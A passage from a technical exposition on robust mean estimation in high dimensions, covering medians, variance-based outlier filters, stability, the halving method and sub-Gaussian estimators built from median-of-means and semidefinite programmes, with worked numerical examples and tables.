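At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards all the data points add up to zero, since otherwise a small move would reduce the total distance. Each data point therefore pulls with the same strength, however far away it is. By symmetry, the geometric median in the running example lies on the diagonal, at some distance s from the true mean. The attacker's points all pull along the diagonal, with a combined strength of 0.1. The clean points are scattered in all directions at a distance of about √(10,000 + s²), so most of their pull cancels out. What remains is a pull of about s/√(10,000 + s²) per point back towards the true mean. The two sides balance when

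0.9 × s/√(10,000 + s²) = 0.1,

which gives s = 11.2. For small ε, the same calculation in d dimensions gives an error of about ε√d.

In high dimensions, clean points are so far from the estimate that moving it several units barely changes the directions in which they pull it. They therefore pull it only weakly back towards the true mean, while the attacker's points all pull in the same direction. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) lists both medians among natural approaches that fail, each with an error of order ε√d. It cites a proof by Lai, Rao and Vempala that an attacker can always cause an error of this order in the geometric median of Gaussian data.

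Both medians have a higher breakdown point than the Tukey median. An attacker needs half the data to make either of them arbitrarily wrong, compared with a third for the Tukey median when the attacker adds points. However, in 10,000 dimensions, the Tukey median's worst error is 0.28 with a tenth of the data corrupted, while the coordinate-wise median can keep its worst error that low only if no more than about 0.2% of the data is corrupted.

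### Discarding distant points

Many analysts would instead remove the outliers and average the remaining points. They cannot identify outliers by their distance from the true mean, because the true mean is unknown. According to Kamath, perhaps the simplest method is to discard any point that is far from a majority of the others.

In the running example, this discards nothing, so the average is still off by 10. The squared distance between two clean points is about 20,000, with 10,000 coming from each point's independent Gaussian scatter across all the coordinates. The squared distance between a clean point and one of the attacker's is also about 20,000, half from the clean point's scatter and half from the attacker's shift of 1 in every coordinate. Both distances are therefore about 141.

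A stricter cutoff does not solve the problem. According to the University of Washington notes, the attacker can still move the average by order ε√d under any cutoff loose enough to keep the clean points.

The identical copies in the example would be easy to spot because they are too close to one another. A careful attacker can avoid that too, by giving the bad points the same Gaussian scatter as the clean ones but centring them 10 units from the true mean. Two bad points are about as far apart as two clean points. The squared distance between a bad point and a clean one averages 20,100 instead of 20,000, but squared distances between clean points have a standard deviation of about 283. No pair of points looks unusual, yet the sample mean is off by 1, more than three times the Tukey median's worst error. The bad points do increase the variance along the line between the two centres, and the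 fast algorithms of 2016 detect this increase.

The table compares the errors in 10,000 dimensions when the attacker adds a tenth of the data, all at one location. It assumes unlimited data.

| Estimator | Bad points at 1 in every coordinate | Bad points at 1,000 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 10 | 10,000 |
| Mean after discarding distant points | 10 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 14 |
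| Geometric median | 11 | 11 |
| Iterated Radon point | 100 | 100,000 |
| Tukey median | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Discarding distant points works perfectly against the crude attack in the last column and not at all against the subtler one.

### The position before 2016

For forty years after Tukey's paper, an analyst with high-dimensional data had to accept either a running time exponential in the dimension or an error that grew with the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the second limitation by noting that, for the kinds of data they studied, every earlier efficient method could tolerate only a fraction of corrupted data that shrank as a power of the dimension.

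The difficulty began well below 10,000 dimensions. In a 1997 retrospective quoted by Kamath, Peter Huber distinguished practical algorithms from theoretical ones, which were designed to prove that a method can tolerate a large fraction of bad data. He wanted methods that could handle "medium sized regression problems, with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so", which seemed to him to rule out everything recently proposed.

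Estimating the mean of 2,000 points in 50 dimensions presents the same choice. The best exact algorithm for the Tukey median would need about 2,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁶², steps. The coordinate-wise median takes a fraction of a second, but an attacker who adds a tenth of the data can move it by 0.99, not counting sampling error, which is about seven times the unavoidable error of 0.14.

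## Finding harmful outliers through excess variance

Nobody knows a fast way to find the emptiest halfspace through a point in high dimensions, so the algorithms of 2016 check the variance of the data in every direction instead. Outliers that move the sample mean a long way also increase the variance in that direction, and a computer can quickly find the direction with the greatest variance, even in 10,000 dimensions.

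### Searching every direction at once

Counting the points in one halfspace gives little guidance about which direction to try next. Variance depends on direction in a much simpler way. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates, then the variance along a direction v of length 1 is v·Σv. An eigenvector of Σ is a vector that Σ scales without turning, and the scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along that vector. The variance is largest along the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

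Power iteration, a standard method, starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by Σ. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the top eigenvector, so the vector soon points almost exactly that way. For n points in d dimensions, one multiplication takes about 2 × n × d steps, because the computer can work from the points without writing out Σ. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, each multiplication takes about 20 seconds at a billion steps per second.

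### Moving the mean adds variance

Suppose the clean points make up a fraction 1−ε of the data and have variance 1 along a direction v. The attacker's points make up the other ε and lie, on average, a distance m further along v. They move the sample mean by s = εm. The variance of the whole dataset along v is

(1−ε) × 1 + ε × (the bad points' own variance) + ε(1−ε)m².

The last term comes from the gap between the two groups. Since m = s/ε, it equals (1−ε)s²/ε. The bad points' own variance cannot be negative, so

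variance along v ≥ (1−ε)(1 + s²/ε).

A small group of points must lie far from the rest to move the mean much, and variance grows with the square of that distance. If a tenth of the data moves the mean by 1, it adds 9 to the variance.

The inequality also works in reverse. If the variance is at most 1+λ in every direction, it is at most 1+λ in the direction in which the attacker moved the mean, whichever that is. Rearranging gives

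s ≤ √(ε(λ+ε)/(1−ε)).

The table applies this to an attacker who adds a tenth of the data, assuming unlimited data.

| Largest variance in any direction | Largest possible error of the sample mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 1.69 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 901 | 10 |

The 0.11 in the first row is less than the unavoidable error of 0.14 because the attack that causes that error raises the variance to 1.12.

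Data that pass this test may still contain outliers. If an attacker scatters bad points in random directions 100 units from the centre in 10,000 dimensions, the bad points look just like clean ones. They pull the mean in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that an algorithm only needs to detect the outliers that affect the estimate.

### Stability

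An attacker who can replace points can also distort the clean part of the data by choosing which points to delete. Deleting the lowest tenth of a standard Gaussian sample along some direction moves the mean of the rest by 0.195. Deleting the most extreme 5% at each end lowers the variance of the rest to 0.62, so the attacker can add outliers along that direction and bring the variance back to normal.

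Stability limits both effects. Diakonikolas and Kane call a clean sample (ε, δ)-stable if every subset that contains at least a fraction 1−ε of its points satisfies two conditions in every direction:

- the mean of the subset is within δ of the true mean;
- the average squared distance of the subset's points from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1.

With unlimited Gaussian data and ε = 0.1, both conditions hold for δ = 0.195. In general, a Gaussian sample of order d/ε² points is very likely to be stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε). The logarithm appears because the most extreme fraction ε on one side of a Gaussian lies about √(2 log(1/ε)) from the centre, so deleting it moves the mean by about ε times that distance. Distributions with heavier tails are less stable. If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε.

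Stability makes the variance test work against an attacker who replaces points. The certificate lemma applies when the clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable and the attacker has replaced a fraction ε of it. If the corrupted data then have variance at most 1+λ in every direction, their sample mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean.

The proof follows the earlier calculation. The surviving clean points have variance of at least 1 − δ²/ε in every direction, so the bad points can contribute only about λ + δ²/ε. The bad points can therefore move the sample mean by at most order δ + √(ελ) from the mean of the surviving clean points, which is within δ of the true mean.

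If λ is of order δ²/ε, the total error is of order δ. For Gaussian data, if the largest variance exceeds 1 by at most order ε log(1/ε), the error is at most of order ε√log(1/ε). This bound does not depend on the dimension, although the number of points needed does.

### The filter

When the data fail the test, the top eigenvector shows where to look for the points responsible. An algorithm called a filter removes some of them and tests again. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that relies only on stability:

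1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v and the variance along it.
3. If this variance is below a set threshold, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε of the points and set the rest to zero.
5. Draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and remove every point that scores above it.
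6. Go back to step 1.

The filter will remove some clean points, since a few of them also lie far out along v. It still works because the bad points account for at least half of the total score.

To see why, suppose the variance along v is 1+λ, with λ several times larger than δ²/ε. Before step 4 sets any scores to zero, the scores of all n points add up to n(1+λ). By stability, the clean points have a variance of about 1 around their own mean, and the gap between that mean and the sample mean adds only a small fraction of λ to their average score. The clean points therefore contribute little more than n to the total, and the bad points contribute at least about two thirds of nλ.

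Step 4 keeps the εn highest scores. There are at most εn bad points, so the kept scores add up to at least as much as the bad points' scores. The clean points whose scores are kept make up at most about a fraction ε of the clean sample. By stability, removing so few clean points hardly changes the clean sample's total score, so their scores can't add up to much. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if ε is small enough and λ exceeds 8δ²/ε, these clean points account for at most half of the total kept score.

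The random cutoff removes each point with probability proportional to its score, so on average each round removes at least as many bad points as clean ones. There are only εn bad points, which limits how many clean points the filter is likely to remove over all the rounds. With probability at least 2/3, the filter never loses more than a fraction 6ε of the clean sample. When it stops, the certificate lemma applies to the remaining points.

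Instead of deleting points at random, an analyst can reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score. The clean points together then never lose more weight than the bad ones. But this version may need about εn rounds, while the random cutoff usually needs only a few on real data.

If the clean data are Gaussian, the filter can also use the known shape of the bell curve. It looks for a cutoff beyond which the data contain several times as many points as a Gaussian would, and removes every point beyond it. More than two thirds of the removed points are then bad. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this kind of filter in their 2016 paper.

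Computer scientists had looked for outliers along the top eigenvector before. Kamath points to 2009 work by Klivans, Long and Servedio on classifiers with a flat boundary. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the 2009 filter was strict enough to remove only outliers, so its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### The filter on the 10,000-dimensional example

In the running example, the attacker places a tenth of the data at (1, 1, ..., 1), which moves the sample mean 10 units along the diagonal. With unlimited data, the variance along the diagonal is 0.9 + 0.09 × 100² = 900.9, compared with 1 for clean data. The variance in every perpendicular direction is 0.9.

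Power iteration finds the diagonal almost exactly after two multiplications by Σ. A random starting vector typically has about a hundredth of its length along the diagonal, and each multiplication increases that part about a thousandfold relative to the rest.

Along the diagonal, the attacker's points are at 100 and the sample mean is at 10, so each bad point scores 90² = 8,100. Nearly all the clean points lie between −5 and 5 and score between 25 and 225. The bad points make up the highest-scoring tenth, so step 4 sets all the clean scores to zero and step 5 removes exactly the bad points. In the next round, the variance is 1 in every direction, and the filter returns the true mean, whereas even the Tukey median was off by 0.14.

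The filter also detects the attack that pairwise distances miss, where the bad points are scattered like the clean ones but centred 10 units away. The variance along the line between the two centres is 10.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A careful attacker can keep the variance just below the threshold, so the filter stops without removing anything. Theory determines the threshold only up to a constant. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that one published implementation uses 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1.

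An attacker who adds a tenth of the data can keep the variance below 1.69 by putting the bad points just under 3 units from the true mean along one direction and giving them ordinary Gaussian scatter in all the others. This moves the sample mean by 0.30, about the same as the worst error of the Tukey median. For smaller ε, the filter does somewhat worse than the Tukey median. The table assumes unlimited data and an attacker who only adds points.

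| ε | Threshold | Largest error below the threshold | Worst error of the Tukey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 1.021 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 |

The ratio between the last two columns grows like √log(1/ε), which is very slow.

If the attacker can replace points, even a threshold of exactly 1 leaves a larger error. Suppose the attacker deletes the lowest tenth of the sample along some direction. The mean of the rest rises to 0.195 and their variance falls to 0.71. The attacker then adds the same number of points 2 units above that mean. The variance along this direction is now 1, as for clean data, but the sample mean is off by 0.39. With the threshold at 1.69, the attacker can put the new points further out and raise the error to 0.54. The unavoidable error at ε = 0.1 is 0.25, and the bound for the Tukey median is 0.52.

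Both parts of this attack contribute an error of order ε√log(1/ε), so tightening the threshold can't remove the logarithmic factor. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid this factor against an attacker who replaces points.

### Choosing weights with a convex programme

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave an algorithm that directly searches for weights that make the variance close to 1 in every direction, instead of removing points in stages. The weights must add up to 1, and no point can have a weight above 1/((1−ε)n), so the algorithm can't ignore more than a fraction ε of the data. Such weights exist, because equal weights on the surviving clean points meet these conditions. By a version of the certificate lemma, any such weights give an accurate weighted mean, even if some bad points keep their weight.

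This would be a convex problem, which standard methods can solve, if the analyst already knew the true mean they are trying to find. The average squared distance from a fixed point along a fixed direction is a linear function of the weights, so any mixture of two good sets of weights would also be good.

The solution is to measure distances from the current weighted mean. If the current weights give too much variance along v, the algorithm fixes v and the current mean, and treats the average squared distance from that mean along v as a function of the weights. This average is 1+λ for the current weights and much less for the ideal weights, which are equal on the surviving clean points. In the running example, equal weights on all the points give 901. The ideal weights give 101, because the clean points have variance 1 and the current mean is 10 units from their centre. A flat boundary therefore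 separates the current weights from the ideal ones, and the algorithm can discard all weights on the same side as the current ones.

The ellipsoid method, a general technique for convex problems, makes a series of such cuts until it finds suitable weights. It runs in polynomial time but is too slow for practical use. Like the filter, it needs only stability and has an error of order δ.

### Halving the dimension

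Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, independently developed another method. They looked for the direction in which the attacker had moved the mean, because the ordinary median along that direction would correct the error. An attacker can mislead anyone who relies only on the natural guess for this direction, the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

For example, an attacker who controls a tenth of the data in 10,000 dimensions could put 1% of the data on one axis, half at +100 and half at −100, and the other 9% at 30 on a second axis. The variance is about 101 along the first axis and 75 along the second, so the first is the top eigenvector. But the outliers on the first axis cancel out, so the mean moves only along the second, by 2.7 units. A filter can deal with this by removing the outliers on the first axis and then finding the second axis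 in a later round.

Lai and colleagues keep half of the directions at each stage instead of one:

1. Remove points far from the coordinate-wise median, or give them less weight.
2. Compute the covariance matrix and divide the space into two halves, one spanned by the d/2 eigenvectors with the most variance and the other by the rest.
3. In the low-variance half, use the sample mean.
4. Project the data onto the high-variance half and repeat. When only one dimension is left, take the median.

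The sample mean is safe in the low-variance half because the attacker can't add much variance to most directions at once. After step 1, every point lies within order √d of the centre, so a fraction ε of the points can add at most order εd to the total variance over all d directions. If one direction in the low-variance half had an excess far above order ε, all d/2 directions in the other half would have at least as much, and the total would exceed that limit. The excess in the low-variance half is therefore at most of order ε, and by the variance inequality the mean has moved by at most order ε there.

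Reducing 10,000 dimensions to one takes about 13 halvings, and each halving adds an error of order ε. These errors are perpendicular, so their squares add and the combined error is of order ε√log d. In the running example, the diagonal has so much more variance than the other directions that it stays in the high-variance half every time. The final median along it is off by 0.14, the same error as the Tukey median's.

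The program took a couple of seconds on a laptop to process 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. This dataset is much larger than the 2,000 by 50 matrix Huber had asked for in 1997, though he was writing about regression, which is a harder problem.

### What the methods assume about the clean covariance

Detecting excess variance requires knowing how much variance the clean data should have. The basic filter and the convex programme therefore assume that the clean covariance matrix is known. The variance can differ between directions, because the analyst can first rescale the data to make it equal.

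If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, an attacker can move the mean further without being detected. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a variance threshold of 9 for this case. Along a direction in which the clean data barely vary, an attacker who adds a tenth of the data can move the mean by almost 1 without reaching the threshold. The guaranteed error is of order √ε, the best possible under such a weak assumption.

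For a Gaussian whose covariance is completely unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) first estimate the covariance and then rescale the data. To estimate the covariance, they treat the products of pairs of coordinates as a new dataset, whose mean gives the covariance, and look for excess variance among the products. This takes at least on the order of d²/ε² points, or about ten billion in 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1.

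The algorithm by Lai and colleagues requires less information. If a Gaussian has equal variance in every direction, the algorithm can estimate that variance from the data. It also works when the variances are unequal and unknown, but with a larger error.

| Method | Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or convex programme | Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) |
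| Filter with a random cutoff | Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε |
| Halving the dimension | Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log d |
| Halving the dimension | Gaussian, unknown covariance, variance at most 1 | √ε × √log d |

Diakonikolas and Kane list the third error with an additional factor of √log(1/ε), which would make it √log d times the first. In practice, √log d matters much less than the √d of earlier methods. In 10,000 dimensions √log d is about 3 and √d is 100, and in a million dimensions they are about 3.7 and 1,000. The √log d factor matters in theory because the fraction of bad data the method can tolerate for a given error still shrinks as the dimension grows.

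### The first experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues presented the first systematic tests of these methods in 2017. A direct implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because the constants in the theory were too conservative. The researchers adjusted the filter by centring the scores on the median along the chosen direction instead of the mean, and by automatically tuning the cutoff until each round discarded between half and one and a half times the expected fraction of outliers.

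In the main test, the clean data were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and a tenth of the data came from a different distribution. The dimension ranged from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per dimension. The benchmark was the mean of the clean points alone, which is roughly the estimate an analyst could get by identifying and removing every outlier.

The filter's error was almost the same as the benchmark's at every dimension. The method of halving the dimension came second, well ahead of the sample mean, the geometric median, the removal of distant points and a method based on random subsets, whose errors all grew with the dimension. The order was the same for every non-trivial kind of outlier tested, but none was designed to stay below the filter's threshold. The tests therefore don't show how the filter performs against an attacker who knows how it works, though the worst-case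 guarantee covers that case.

A second test estimated the covariance matrix of data with 5% outliers in 10 to 100 dimensions. Memory limited the sample to 200 points per dimension. In high dimensions, the filter's error exceeded the benchmark by about 0.0001, while the error of the method of Lai and colleagues exceeded it by 0.1 to 2.

The third test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A well-known 2008 study by Novembre and colleagues had plotted each person's position along the two directions of greatest variance and found that the plot resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial points, which made up a tenth of the resulting total. The map disappeared, and discarding distant points did not bring it back. The filter largely restored it. Of the other methods they tried, only that of Lai and colleagues produced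 a recognisable map, and it was somewhat more distorted than the filter's.

They judged the maps by eye because there is no correct map to compare them with. The filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample. A filter finds points that differ from the majority but cannot determine whether they are errors.

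### Faster versions

One round of the filter takes about nd steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. But an attacker can put groups of outliers in up to d perpendicular directions and force the filter to find them one at a time, for a total of nd² steps. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 28 hours at a billion steps per second, while reading the data takes nd steps, or 10 seconds.

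*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) removed the extra factor of d. Its algorithm starts with a guess at the mean and looks for weights on the data points that minimize the largest variance around that guess in any direction. If the guess is good, the weights give an accurate weighted mean. If it is too far off, no weights can make the variance small, and the calculation that proves this also gives a better guess, closer to the true mean by a constant factor.

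The algorithm's running time also grows as ε shrinks. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, give it as about nd/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁶ is a million, so in 10,000 dimensions the algorithm could take a hundred times as long as the filter does in its worst case.

Dong and colleagues eliminated this factor as well, reaching a running time of about nd for any ε. They score each point in many directions at once, giving the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a single round can deal with outliers in several places. A parameter α controls how strongly the weights favor high-variance directions. At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean. As α grows, the score approaches that of the ordinary filter, which uses only the top eigenvector. In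 their experiments, values in between worked better than either extreme. The error is of the same order as the filter's for Gaussian data and for data with variance at most 1.

Depersin and Lecué found another nearly-linear-time algorithm at about the same time. For data with bounded variance, it is much less likely to give a badly wrong estimate, but its proven constants are poor. As *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) states the result, the algorithm divides the data into blocks, and the guarantee requires at least 300 blocks for every bad point, so it covers at most one bad point in 300.

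A running time of nd is close to the fastest possible, because reading all the data takes that long. But the analyst has to know an upper bound on the variance of the clean data. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses a nearly-linear-time method when such a bound is available and a slower polynomial-time one otherwise.

However fast it runs, the filter needs enough data. In a clean Gaussian sample of n points in d dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², because some direction always looks unusually spread out by chance. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, this is 1.21, below the threshold of 1.69. With only 10,000 points, it is 4, so the filter would delete clean points even if there were no outliers.

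Anderson and Phillips correct for this by adding a term of order √(d/n) to the threshold. With this and other adjustments, several of the newer methods came close to the mean of the clean points, even with fewer points than dimensions. Dong and colleagues' scoring method was the most consistently accurate when the clean data were roughly Gaussian. Anderson and Phillips also tested the methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent their inputs. Embeddings are not necessarily Gaussian, and the results were less consistent, but the adjusted methods could still improve substantially on the sample mean.

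## Computable points that are central in every direction

The filter deals with altered samples, but unaltered data can also contain extreme values. Statisticians studying that problem arrived at a condition much closer to Tukey's. Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector*, split the data into groups and looked for a point close to most of the group averages in every direction. Hopkins (2020), in *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time*, showed how to find such a point in polynomial time.

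### Honest extreme values

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian. Suppose a measurement is always 0, except for a one-in-a-million chance of being 1,000 or −1,000, both equally likely. The true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. About one in a thousand samples of 1,000 points contains an extreme value, which moves the sample mean by 1. For Gaussian data with the same standard deviation, the sample mean is off by more than about 0.10 in only one sample in a thousand.

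The sample mean is usually accurate both for Gaussian data and for data where we know only a bound on the standard deviation, but its rare errors can be much larger in the second case. Let β be the failure probability that the analyst will accept. For n Gaussian points with standard deviation 1, the sample mean has an error of order √(log(1/β)/n) with probability 1−β. If we know only that the standard deviation is at most 1, the guarantee weakens to order √(1/(βn)), and Kamath notes that the error is that large for some distributions.

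### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator, which dates from the 1980s, addresses this problem for single numbers. It splits the n points at random into k equal groups, averages each group, and returns the median of the k averages. In the example above, an extreme value distorts one group's average but hardly affects the median.

More generally, if the data have standard deviation 1, each group average has variance k/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within √(10k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 90%. The median can be further away only if at least half the averages are, and with 100 groups the chance of this is less than one in 10²². Because this chance falls exponentially with k, about log(1/β) groups are enough to keep it below β. The error is then of order √(log(1/β)/n), as for Gaussian data.

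The analyst has to choose β first, because using more groups makes failure less likely but makes each group's average less precise. Hopkins notes that if we know only that the variance is finite, no single estimator can match the Gaussian guarantee at every β.

### Close to most averages in every direction

Averaging the groups is just as easy in many dimensions, but it is less clear which median to take. Stanislav Minsker used the geometric median of the group averages. Its guarantee is much better than the sample mean's, but the dimension d multiplies the logarithm. The table gives each guarantee, up to constant factors, for a million points in 10,000 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction.

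| Failure probability β | Sample mean, √(d/(βn)) | Geometric median of averages, √(d log(1/β)/n) | Gaussian-like guarantee, √(d/n) + √(log(1/β)/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.102 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.103 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.104 |

Splitting the million points into 100 groups shows where the extra factor comes from. Each group average lies a straight-line distance of about 1 from the true mean, so a ball around the true mean needs a radius of about 1 to contain most of them, even though a typical average is only 0.01 away along any one direction chosen in advance.

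Lugosi and Mendelson compared candidate points in a tournament, where one point defeats another if more than half of the group averages are closer to it. They proved that the true mean very probably defeats every point more than some distance r away from it. Their estimator is the point that minimizes the distance to the furthest rival it fails to defeat, and it lies within 2r of the true mean. This achieves the Gaussian-like guarantee in the table's last column, up to constants, for any data with finite variance. The constants are large because they were chosen to keep the proof simple. For the million points in the table, the proven bound is 80 instead of 0.1.

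Hopkins credits Jerry Li with a simpler description of the winner. It is the point that minimises the largest distance, over all directions, between its projection and the median of the projected averages. The proof also works for any point that meets the looser condition that, in every direction, at most a fraction p of the averages lie a distance r or more beyond it. Later papers call such a point a combinatorial centre.

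With r = 0 and p = 1/2, ignoring ties, this condition requires the point to have Tukey depth 1/2. The slack r makes the condition achievable. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 averages form the corners of a simplex, so no point has a depth above 1/100 among them. If the averages are roughly Gaussian, then in some direction all 100 even lie on the same side of the true mean, about 0.1 away. Lugosi and Mendelson's result implies that a slack of order √(d/n) + √(k/n), or 0.1 + 0.01 here, is enough for the true mean to satisfy the condition with p = 0.01. The chance of failure is exponentially small in k.

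Any two points that satisfy the condition with p below 1/2 are less than 2r apart. Along the line that joins them, more than half of the averages are less than r beyond the first point toward the second, and more than half are less than r beyond the second toward the first. At least one average is in both groups, so the gap is less than 2r. Any such point is therefore a good estimate of the mean.

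Finding a point that is central in every direction looked as hard as finding the Tukey median. Even checking a given point the obvious way means testing a number of directions exponential in the dimension d, because a different set of averages may be far from the point in each direction. Lugosi and Mendelson called the computation "a nontrivial challenge".

### Checking every direction at once

To check a candidate point x, we need to find the direction u in which the most group averages lie at least r beyond x. This is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are u and a 0-or-1 variable for each group. A group's variable may be 1 only if its average is at least r beyond x along u, and the aim is to maximise the number of 1s.

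Hopkins replaced the unknowns with a matrix of d + k + 1 rows that holds all the products of two unknowns. The conditions on u and on the groups then become linear conditions on the matrix's entries. A matrix that comes from a single direction has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row. This rank requirement makes the problem hard, so Hopkins dropped it and required instead that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite programme, an optimisation over matrices that standard methods can solve in polynomial time.

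Without the rank requirement, a solution can be a blend of many directions, each with its own set of distant groups. The allowed blends form a convex set, so an algorithm can move steadily towards the best one instead of trying directions one by one. Each direction on its own is still an allowed solution, so the maximum over blends is at least as large as the true maximum. If the maximum over blends is at most 1% of the groups, no direction has more than 1% of the group averages far from the point, and the point passes.

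The risk is that blending might raise the maximum so much that even the true mean fails. Hopkins proved that this almost never happens, in two steps:

1. A group can count as distant only if it contributes at least r to a sum of distances along the blend. By a theorem of Yurii Nesterov, blending can make the largest such sum at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times what a single direction gives. For averages of honest data, the single-direction sum is small enough on average.
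2. Changing one group average, however drastically, changes the programme's maximum by at most one group. The maximum is therefore very unlikely to be far from its expected value.

A simpler test would use only the variance of the averages. If a third of them were at least r away in some direction, the variance in that direction would be at least r²/3, so a smaller variance rules this out. But the test can fail when only one group is spoiled, because a single very extreme average can make the variance enormous.

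To find a point instead of checking one, Hopkins used a larger semidefinite programme that searches for a point together with the proof that it passes. Let T be the total variance of the data over all directions and L the largest variance in any direction. With probability at least 1−β, the error is at most a constant times

√(T/n) + √(L log(1/β)/n).

This matches Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee, which can be improved by at most a constant factor for Gaussian data. It is consistent with the NP-hardness of computing the Tukey median, because the group averages come from random data and the point only has to be approximately central.

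### Faster algorithms

Hopkins presented the algorithm as a proof that polynomial time is possible and advised against running it. Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, put its running time at order n²⁴ + nd. Within about a year, three groups had reduced the running time to a practical level.

*Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett, 2019) uses the smaller programme to check a point. When a point fails, the solution also gives a direction in which many averages lie far from it. The algorithm takes a step in that direction and checks again, and about log d steps are enough. *A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (Lei, Luh and colleagues, 2019) avoids semidefinite programmes and needs only top eigenvectors, which power iteration finds quickly. Depersin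 and Lecué start from the coordinate-wise median of the averages and find each step with a fast semidefinite programme that Cheng and colleagues designed for corrupted data.

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions with 100 groups.

| Algorithm | Order of running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | n²⁴ + nd | 10⁷² |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | n^3.5 + n²d | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
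| Lei and colleagues | n²d | 10⁸ |
| Depersin and Lecué, at high confidence | nd + k²d | 10⁶ |

### Spectral centres

The tool for corrupted data worked so well on heavy tails that the two problems seemed closely related. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, explained the relation with one definition. A point is a spectral centre of a dataset if the data can be reweighted so that the weighted average squared distance from the point is at most some limit s² along every direction. As in the convex programme for corrupted data, no weight may exceed 1/((1−ε)n), so at most a fraction ε of the n points can have zero weight.

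For corrupted data, the analyst applies this definition to the data points, and the weighted mean is accurate if the weights make the variance small. The analyst applies it to the group averages when the data are heavy-tailed.

This works because spectral and combinatorial centres are equivalent up to constant factors. Suppose the weights exclude at most 10% of the points and the weighted variance around a centre is at most s² in every direction. If more than 20% of the points were over 3s from the centre along some direction, they would carry more than a ninth of the weight, and the variance in that direction would exceed 9s²/9 = s². So in every direction at least 80% of the points are within 3s of the centre.

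The converse is harder to prove. If no weights give a small variance, then by a duality theorem some fixed blend of directions gives a large variance for every choice of weights. More than a tenth of the points are then far away when measured along the blend. Hopkins and colleagues draw a direction at random from the blend and show that, with positive probability, at least 1% of the points are far away along it. So if fewer than 1% of the points are far from a given point in every direction, that point must be a spectral centre. *Robustifying Markowitz* (2022) gives a version in which the distance grows by a factor of at most 5.

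Running the filter on the group averages therefore also solves the heavy-tailed problem. Hopkins and colleagues proved that a version of the filter finds weights whose largest variance is at most 60 times the smallest possible, if ε is at most 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent also works, though their bound on its running time is worse.

Like the Tukey median, a spectral centre has to be central in every direction, whereas the coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't have to be. The Tukey median depends on how many points lie on each side of it, but a spectral centre depends on how far away the points are. For example, a point 3 units from the centre of a standard Gaussian is a spectral centre if the limit on the variance is 10, because the average squared distance from it in any direction is at most 1 + 3² = 10. Yet its Tukey depth is only about 0.001. If the limit is close to 1, a spectral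 centre has to lie near the middle, where the Tukey depth is also high.

### Twenty bad points in 100 groups

Grouping also protects against an attacker. Suppose an attacker has replaced 20 of 1,000 points and the analyst splits the data into 100 groups of 10. Each bad point is in one group, so at most 20 groups are spoiled and at least 80 are clean. If the attacker does not know the grouping, some bad points will share a group by chance, and on average about 18 groups will be spoiled.

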